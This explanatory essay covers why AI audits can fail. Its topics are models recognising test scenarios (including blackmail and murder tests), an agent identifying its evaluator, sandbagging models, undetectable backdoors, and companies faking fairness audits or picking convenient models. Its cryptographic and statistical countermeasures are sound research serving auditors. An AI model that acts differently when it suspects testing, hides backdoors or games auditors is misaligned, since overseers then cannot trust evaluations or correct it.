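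Mythos Preview voiced clear suspicion that it was being tested mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at testing. If auditors discarded those transcripts, they would have plenty of evidence about mild temptations but little about the situations that matter most. The model might also have been suspicious in the remaining transcripts, because models do not always write their suspicions down.

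Anthropic has sometimes declined to publish results for this reason. Its October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, left out the full results of tests that gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often said it recognised the scenarios. Because all the tests were variants of the same three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them when it didn't say so.

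Another response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now bases some scenarios on transcripts of real work inside the company and runs them on realistic infrastructure. This is hard to do well. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the Institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its human operators was.

The Institute's own audits are also more reassuring if their tests are realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of research by four leading models. That finding is better evidence of how the models behave in real work if they thought the tests were real work.

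Auditors can also look for evidence beyond their own tests. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of the models' use inside the company, studies of their internal activity and testing by outside organisations. Transcripts of real work are especially useful because they contain no test for the model to recognise. But they seldom include the rare, high-stakes situations that auditors build tests to create, and a model may still suspect someone is watching.

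Auditors can't use any of these methods to determine exactly how far to discount a clean result, so their final judgment has to reflect some uncertainty. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

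## Can an audit be trusted when the company controls the answers it receives?

A company that recognises an auditor's questions can answer them differently from its customers' questions. Auditors face the same problem when a model detects that it is being tested, except that here the company does the concealing. Car emissions regulators faced this problem long before AI regulators did.

### Volkswagen in the laboratory and on the road

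Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software designed to cheat emissions tests. In the official laboratory tests, the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software recognised this sequence and ran the car in a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides. In ordinary driving, the software cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

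The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating them would not have helped. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two further rounds of checks after a car went on sale. Manufacturers had to test cars already in use, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory, but neither programme showed a problem. The EPA had good reason to expect cheating, because it had been catching manufacturers with such software or devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973.

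The evidence came from outsiders who measured the exhaust on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment on board. In the standard test at a state laboratory, two of the cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both cars were Volkswagens.

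The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so real traffic alone could not explain why the other two exceeded it. But the third car also exceeded the limit about tenfold on a hilly route. Some difference between laboratory and road results can therefore occur without cheating, and an auditor who compares the two needs to know how large a difference to expect.

The road tests also did not establish the cause. For more than 18 months afterwards, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A university found the discrepancy, but getting the explanation took agencies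 with the power to punish the company.

Discovering the violations earlier would have required little money and no new legal authority. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the road study at about $69,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) already allowed the EPA to test any car under normal driving conditions. A week after announcing the violations, the agency sent manufacturers a letter by Bunker (2015), *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, telling them to expect such tests in addition to the standard ones.

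An AI auditor can copy the road test by collecting some answers unannounced, as a customer would, and comparing them with the answers the company supplies for the audit. For a hiring tool, the auditor might submit a few applications through the employer's public website. The auditor can also keep part of the official test unpublished. Regulators had told Volkswagen and every other manufacturer exactly what a test would look like.

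### What a black-box fairness audit certifies

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's AI model treats men and women alike. An auditor with black-box access sends the model 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women. The model approves 120 of the men (60%) and 104 of the women (52%). The difference of eight percentage points is called the demographic parity gap. If the rules allow a gap of at most five points, the lender fails.

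The lender can pass just by telling the auditor that it would approve six more of the women. Their reported approval rate rises to 55% and the gap falls to five points, while customers still get the old decisions. The auditor calculates the gap correctly, but only for the answers it received.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum number of altered answers needed to hide a gap larger than permitted as (*d* − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ, rounded up, where *d* is the true gap, *ε* is the permitted gap and *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of people in the smaller group. For the lender, this is (0.08 − 0.05) × 200 = 6. An audit of a small minority is especially easy to fake. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, two altered answers could hide the same three points, because each answer would move the women's approval rate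 much further.

How easily a company can manipulate an audit also depends on the fairness measure. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) call the parity gap the easiest measure to manipulate, because it depends only on how many people in each group get a yes, whether or not those people should have got one.

Meta's public library of advertisements had a similar weakness. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search the library for scams. The company then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, so the regulators were looking at a part of the platform that Meta had already cleaned.

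Companies can also mislead an auditor without meaning to. The same paper mentions a study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation during which the company changed the algorithm under study without notice. Even accurate measurements could therefore have failed to describe what users normally saw.

### Why clever questions don't help much

A company can answer every question truthfully and then change its model the next day. In 2022, Yan and Zhang proposed a standard for audits whose results would still hold after such a change. Under this standard, the company must keep the answers it has already given, since the auditor can ask the same questions again, but it may change any other decision. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if no permitted change could move the gap by more than a small amount fixed in advance.

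If a model is simple, an auditor can work out most of its decisions from a few well-chosen questions. For example, if the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income level, asking about a few applicants near the cut-off is enough to infer nearly every other decision. The auditor might hope to do something similar with a complicated model by choosing each question based on the previous answers.

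Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that when a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, no auditing strategy can give a stronger guarantee than picking people at random, in the right proportions from each group. Such a model's answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next, so all that matters is how many people in each group the auditor asks about.

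Random questions give only a very weak guarantee. An auditor might ask about 50 men and 50 women from a population of 500 men and 500 women, and find that the model approves 30 of each, a gap of zero. The company could then switch to a model that gives those 100 people the same answers but approves all the other men and rejects all the other women. The new model would approve 480 of the 500 men (96%) and 30 of the 500 women (6%), a gap of 90 points. The company could equally choose a model with a 90-point gap in the women's favour.

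The distance between these two extremes is 2 minus the share of men asked about minus the share of women asked about. In the example it is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8, or 180 percentage points. To reduce it to 10 points, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of the population.

The result covers only yes-or-no decisions, two groups, and measures that compare rates between the groups. It also assumes that the auditor can only ask questions, and that the answers are genuine when the company gives them. The auditor can still estimate the current model's gap well by asking random questions, but the answers don't constrain which model the company uses next.

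The worst case is also extreme, because a lender that approved every man would soon lose money. A real company would probably move the gap much less than the theorem allows. No real model can produce every possible pattern of decisions, so Godinot and colleagues extended the argument to models that can match any set of answers to the auditor's questions while keeping a limited error rate elsewhere. They reached the same conclusion about random questions.

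They also tested about 500 settings of four common types of model, measuring how much room for manipulation each left after random audits of 10% of the people in three data sets. On income data for 22,268 people, simple linear models left very little room, while the most flexible models, built from decision trees, left almost the theoretical maximum. The difference was much smaller on data about reoffending.

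A company could therefore make itself easier to audit by committing to a simple type of model. But the auditor has to know the type, because auditing a model of unknown type is mathematically the same as auditing one that can do anything. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

### Spot checks for altered answers

A company might also lie during the audit, as the lender did about the six women. To notice this, the auditor needs something to compare the answers with. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study auditors who have their own set of cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a content filter should clearly allow. If the company's answers disagree with the known ones more often than honest answers would, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

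The collection has to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a company knows what the auditor would find believable, it can always give answers that look both honest and fair, as long as such a set of answers exists. Public data sets are convenient for auditors, but like the published driving sequence, they aren't secret.

Spot checks make the idea easy to quantify. The auditor mixes some questions with known answers into the audit and treats the company as dishonest if any of those answers has changed. The probability of catching an alteration, as Godinot and colleagues calculate it, is

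1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

The symbols are as follows:

- *n* is the number of questions in the audit.
- *m* is the number of questions to which the company gives an altered answer.
- *k* is the number of check questions, whose true answers the auditor already knows.
- *q* is the probability that a check question looks like any other question to the company, so that the company cannot take care to answer it truthfully.

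This is the same formula as for several independent reviewers, with *qm*/*n* as the chance that one check exposes the company. Suppose the company alters 50 of 1,000 answers and cannot recognise any of the checks, so *q* = 1. Each check then has a 5% chance of exposing it. With 20 checks, the auditor catches the company 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of the time, and with 60 checks, 95% of the time.

| Altered answers out of 1,000 | Caught with 20 checks | Caught with 60 checks |
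|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 95% |
| 50, if the company recognises half the checks (*q* = 0.5) | 40% | 78% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |

A company often needs to alter only a few answers, which makes the alterations hard to catch. The lender altered six answers out of 400, or 1.5%, so 20 perfectly disguised checks would expose it only about 26% of the time.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting known answers either by asking people to label the cases or by putting the questions to the service the public uses. If people supply the labels, even an honest company's model will sometimes make mistakes, so one mismatch proves little. An answer from the public service is better evidence because it is what a customer would have received. The company might still have updated its model between the two answers, so the auditor should collect both at about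 the same time.

### Hiding the audit in a larger set of questions

The lender could get away with six altered answers because it knew exactly which 400 applications counted. In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues proposed a procedure that withholds this knowledge. It has three steps:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of cases, several times the size of the audit or at least twice as large.
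2. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers. The fingerprint does not reveal the answers, but the company can no longer change them unnoticed.
3. The auditor picks cases at random and retrieves only those answers, through a technique called private information retrieval. This lets someone look up an entry in a database while its owner cannot tell which entry they looked up.

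The auditor then calculates the gap as usual. The company hands over no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters if it regards the model as a trade secret.

The cryptography prevents the company from tailoring its answers to the auditor's selection. The company can still falsify answers throughout the larger set, but it cannot be sure of the result, because a random selection may show a somewhat larger or smaller gap than the whole set. To pass reliably, it has to reduce the gap in the whole set well below the permitted level.

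One of the paper's calculations, based on data about reoffending, shows how much this can help. The model's gap between racial groups was 16.4 points, and the company wanted to hide half of it. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to alter 39 answers (2.8%). The larger set in the new procedure had 2,778 cases. Godinot and colleagues assumed that the company would remove the whole gap to be as safe as possible, which meant altering 156 answers (5.6%). With 50 spot checks and *q* = 0.8, the chance of catching the company rose from 68% to 90%.

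That improvement depends on the company's caution. The chance that a spot check finds an altered answer depends on the proportion altered, not the total number. A bolder company could remove just half the gap across the whole set by altering about 78 answers. This is again 2.8%, so the spot checks would work no better than before. But the company would then be right at the permitted limit and would fail the fairness test about half the time. Altering more answers would reduce that risk but increase the risk of exposure.

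The theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough for the company to pass with a chosen probability, but it does not prove that the company needs that many. The paper's detection rates therefore apply to one cautious strategy, and a company that planned more cleverly might be detected less often.

In some cases the procedure barely helps. For a model that detected hate speech, the gap between languages was only 0.8 points, and the smaller group made up about 8% of the cases. The company could hide half of that gap by altering so few answers that 50 spot checks caught it 1.5% of the time in an ordinary audit and 2.8% of the time under the new procedure. Choosing equal numbers of cases from each group would make such an audit harder to fake.

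The extra work is modest. The company has to run its model on more cases, but it does not have to change or retrain the model. Looking up one entry in a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kibibytes of data. A lookup in an 8-gibibyte database took 3.6 seconds. These figures exclude the preparation that both sides do once at the start.

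The regulator also needs the authority to impose the procedure, and the agreed cases have to resemble those the model handles in practice. Most importantly, the cryptography doesn't check whether customers receive the answers the company committed to. Only the spot checks do that, so the auditor still needs to test the model as customers use it. Godinot and colleagues call the procedure a proof of concept. A stronger version would let the auditor send encrypted questions directly to the model, without an agreed set of cases, but this is still slow and often requires changes to the model.

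### Picking the most convenient model

A company can also influence an audit without altering any answers. Developers normally train many versions of a model before choosing one, and versions that are equally accurate overall often disagree about particular people. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens if a company searches these versions for one that gives the answer it wants. The company then uses that model openly, and its answers to the auditor are genuine.

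They ran the experiment on four public data sets. For each, they chose a reference model by taking the most accurate of several hundred candidates, as a developer with no stake in the outcome might. They then trained a much larger pool of models and kept those whose error was within 1% of the reference model's. Finally, they counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision.

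| Decision | People tested | Decision reversible | Reversible with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest within two years | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Good or bad credit risk (Germany) | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The stricter checks required each model to do about as well as the reference model on several measures of accuracy and one of fairness, the impact ratio. This is the approval rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured, and New York City's hiring law requires bias audits to report it. An employer could therefore choose a model to reject a particular applicant and still pass such an audit.

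Reversing different people's decisions usually required different models, so no company could reverse them all at once. The method is most useful in a dispute over a single case, such as a lawsuit by a rejected borrower. The two smallest data sets were the easiest to exploit, probably because models trained on little data differ more in their predictions. Four data sets are too few to say what is typical.

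Selection can also change an overall estimate. Chou and colleagues trained models to estimate how much of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California was due to climate change. The reference model's estimate was 32%. Models within 1% of its accuracy gave estimates from −11%, which would mean that climate change had reduced the risk, to 48%. Stricter checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%. An oil company facing a claim for damages would have a reason to present the lowest figure.

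A cruder method is to edit a finished model's internal numbers until it gives the desired answer. This could reverse almost any individual decision in the four data sets, but it leaves more evidence. Chou and colleagues set out which audits would expose each method:

| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Model picked from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Missed | Missed |
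| Also black-box testing | Missed | Missed |
| Also the training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| Also a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

These entries come from reasoning about what each auditor could see, not from trials with auditors. "Caught" means that the evidence would be there to find, though earlier experiments with code and research records suggest that many reviewers would overlook it. "Missed" is more definite, because the auditor would not have the evidence. Rerunning the company's code on its data would produce the same model, since the company really did train it that way. The evidence of selection is in the models the company threw away, which it has no obligation to mention.

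The proposed remedy is for the company to register, before it starts its search, which kinds of model it will try, with which settings, and how it will choose among them. The auditor can then check that the final model is the one the plan selects. Researchers running drug trials already specify their statistical analysis in advance. Chou and colleagues think the method suits analyses that happen only once, such as DNA evidence or an expert's model in a court case. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards for high-stakes models and found none that required it.

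Registration is easier to trust in a drug trial because the results don't exist when the researchers write the plan. In a lawsuit, both sides may have had the data for years. A company could privately search for settings that favour it and then register a plan that leads to them. A regulator could make this harder by specifying the plan or by testing the chosen model on data the company has never seen.

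Nobody knows how often companies search for convenient models, and Chou and colleagues doubt that anyone could find out. They point out that a company could do this without intending to. A developer might tell an AI coding agent to improve a particular number, and the agent might try thousands of models and report only the best. A registered plan would expose this too, because the agent's search would not match the plan.

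Companies that constantly update their models can't plan every search in advance, so Chou and colleagues recommend that they keep a dated copy of each version. A customer who contests a decision can then have it checked against the model that produced it, and the company can't substitute a more favorable model after the complaint arrives.

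## What can attention alone never guarantee?

Even an auditor who never overlooks a failure and works with an honest company can test only a small sample of what a system will do. If the system passes every test, the auditor can set an upper limit on its failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. Some planted flaws can also escape every practical test. A mathematical proof can give a stronger guarantee, but only for a precisely stated property.

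### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses. The chance that one randomly chosen test comes out clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

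*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, an auditor who finds no failures in *n* tests can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Clean tests | Ceiling on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
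| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 1,500 patients suffers liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

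If reviewers notice only a share *h* of the failures in front of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean tests rises to 3/(*hn*). The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* noticed 45% of silent defects. At that rate, 3,000 apparently clean tests would still allow up to one failure in 450, or about 2,200 a day. If reviewers can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, the tests set no upper limit on how often it occurs.

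### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the auditor draws tests at random from the situations the system will handle. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 10% of conversations in Welsh and never in English, and 2% of its users write in Welsh. If it has a million conversations a day, it will give dangerous advice in about 2,000 of them, or 0.2%. An auditor who tests it only in English will find no failures, whether they run 3,000 tests or three million.

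A failure rate describes a system's behavior on a particular set of inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models produced extremely long or repetitive answers, using several artificial sources of prompts. The estimates varied substantially with the source, and the researchers warn against treating any of them as the rate in real use.

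The tests also have to be independent. An auditor might write 30 prompts and run each one 100 times, for 3,000 tests. If 1% of all prompts reliably cause a failure, the chance that none of the 30 does is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. Repeating the prompts doesn't reduce that chance, so the 3,000 tests are no more likely to find this kind of failure than running each prompt once.

An audit that tries many prompts only once each can miss failures that depend on chance. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each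 one 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Harmless changes in the wording of a request could also shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor can't safely assume that a result for one wording holds for another.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, the kind of standard engineers set for life-critical systems. Software that just met this standard would average ten billion hours between failures, so waiting for one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of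 three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the standard would take three times as long, without a single failure.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 removals. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

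Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either, since Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that engineers can't assume the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of 1,000.

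Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. AI developers have a similar advantage because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once and each answer takes seconds. But they may need a very low failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can produce many failures.

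Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests with no failures. At one cent each, the tests would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford, but judging three billion answers is harder. An AI judge with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would wrongly flag three million answers, and someone would have to check those before concluding that no test had failed.

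### Forecasting failures that tests did not produce

Researchers can learn more from each test by estimating how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful answer, even when the model had not given it. If a prompt had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting instructions for making a poison gas, one ordinary test of it would almost certainly show a refusal.

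The risk of the worst prompt in 100, the worst in 1,000 and so on tends to rise along a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. The researchers then fitted this line to the ten riskiest prompts in their sample and extended it to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

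A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but a forecast of one in 10,000 could still mean anything from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The method's forecasts of the worst risks were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, while some models receive billions of requests a day. They also assumed that the test prompts resembled those in real use, which may not hold if people change their prompts after seeing how the model responds.

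Another way to estimate how often a model fails is to make failures more common, then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues altered each model to give more harmful answers. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. However, the estimate becomes unreliable if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does.

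For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion answers from a small model, found the rare ones that showed an unwanted behaviour, and tested whether various methods could produce similar examples without sampling on that scale. Asking the model to show the behaviour took little compute, but the results differed greatly from those that occurred naturally. Training the model on real examples worked better, but finding enough of them required the mass sampling that the researchers were trying to avoid.

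All of these methods also require someone to name the behaviour in advance. For example, a forecast of how often a model will explain how to make a poison gas can't be used to predict whether it will delete a customer's files.

### Flaws that no practical test can find

The difficulties so far come from having too few tests or the wrong ones, but a dishonest developer can also create a flaw that no practical test will find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or reject. The flaw is a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly changing the input. A developer could sell use of the backdoor to people whose loan applications would otherwise fail.

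The theorem has two main versions:

- **Black-box access:** a developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **White-box access:** for certain simple kinds of model, the auditor can't feasibly tell a model with a backdoor from a sound one, even with a full description of the model and its training data. For one of these kinds, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any efficient program.

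Here "efficient" means that the running time does not grow explosively as the problem gets larger. Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions, but much of modern computer security depends on similar ones. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), the backdoors' invisibility is as certain as the security of state-of-the-art encryption.

Any efficient test would flag models with the backdoor almost exactly as often as sound ones, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. A second auditor, a checklist or another month of work would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from a developer they don't trust has to accept the risk of a backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor detect the tampering.

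These theorems show what a malicious developer could do to particular kinds of model. They don't show that accidental flaws are equally hard to find or that any large language model on the market contains such a backdoor, and they don't cover every way of planting one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs should trigger the behaviour, an auditor with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, though getting the examples may be the hardest part.

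### Removing a flaw without finding it

Some of the same researchers later found a partial defence. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them and does no harm if there were none.

The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find 23 + 58, you pick a random number, say 40, and ask for 23 + 40 and 58 − 40 instead of asking for the sum directly. The program answers 63 and 18. You then ask for 63 + 18 and get 81, the right answer.

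All three answers will be correct in at least 0.85³, or about 61%, of attempts. If you repeat the process with 101 different random numbers and take the most common result, you will be right about 99% of the time. This works even if the program always gets 23 + 58 wrong, because you hardly ever ask it that question. Someone who planted an error there would gain almost nothing, and you would never learn about it.

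Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to some prediction tasks. Their method gives predictions that are accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. This guarantee holds even if the model's developer is dishonest, but it requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, as when a house's price is close to a weighted sum of its size, age and other features.

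No one knows how to split a request for legal advice into random questions whose answers combine into the right advice, so the method doesn't yet apply to most of what chatbots do. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. Extra training is easier to apply, and it restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's game. But the 2022 paper shows that some backdoors survive further training, so developers can't rely on it to remove every planted flaw.

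### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different limit applies even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete your files. If one existed, you could use it to find out whether any program, A, ever finishes. You would write a new program that runs A in a sealed-off part of the computer, where A can't touch your files, and then deletes them. The new program would delete your files only if A finishes, so the checker's result would tell you whether A finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every case.

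The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that only prints "hello" and stops will never delete a file. A checker can also handle many programs correctly if it can answer "don't know" for the rest. Programmers can make checking easier by writing in a restricted style, for instance by giving every loop a fixed limit.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its inputs and outputs. Such a model can receive only a finite number of inputs, so an auditor could in principle try them all. In practice there are far too many. If the model recognises 100,000 different tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to the theorem's conditions.

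### The proof that nobody could read

Mathematicians often prove facts about infinitely many cases without examining each one. According to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, infinitely many special points of a certain function all lie on one line. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains that checking huge numbers of cases could not settle it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

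The proof is about 17 million lines long, far too long for anyone to read. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel rejects a proof if even one step is invalid, regardless of the proof's length or the reliability of the AI that wrote it. The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

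People still had to check what the computer had proved. A proof can pass every test and still be worthless if its final statement differs subtly from the Riemann hypothesis, or if one of its steps assumes the result. The statement in Alpöge's proof was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published it 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

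Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof established this statement and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also checked whether it could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Such a check is a good way to catch a faulty definition. One of the independent checking programs he used took about three and a quarter minutes to check the whole proof.

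The checking software could have bugs too. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to rely on this alone. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, therefore come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not run.

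People still need to read carefully to understand a proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said soon after the release that no human yet understood this one, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. But checking that the proof is correct no longer requires anyone to be able to follow it.

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Readers easily miss a plus that should be a minus, because the line around it still looks reasonable. Lean would reject the first step that didn't follow. But it would accept a theorem with the wrong sign if the proof established that version, so people have to read the statement carefully.

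### Why few AI systems come with a proof

Loeffler and Stoll could write an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had already defined every term in it. Nobody has defined honesty, flattery or harm that precisely. To prove that a chatbot never helps anyone make a weapon, you would first have to specify every piece of text that would help, in every language, for readers with any level of knowledge.

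A simple filter can guarantee a property that is easy to state, such as "the answer contains none of these 500 phrases", but the chatbot could still say the same thing in other words. In their experiment, Xun and colleagues used things a program could recognise, such as swear words or Chinese characters, to stand in for broader kinds of misbehaviour. That let them label a billion answers automatically, but a model that never swears can still be abusive.

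Many properties also depend on facts outside the model. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, and whether a strange code change is sabotage may depend on why the model made it. A proof about the model's calculations would have to describe these things mathematically, and the guarantee would be only as good as that description.

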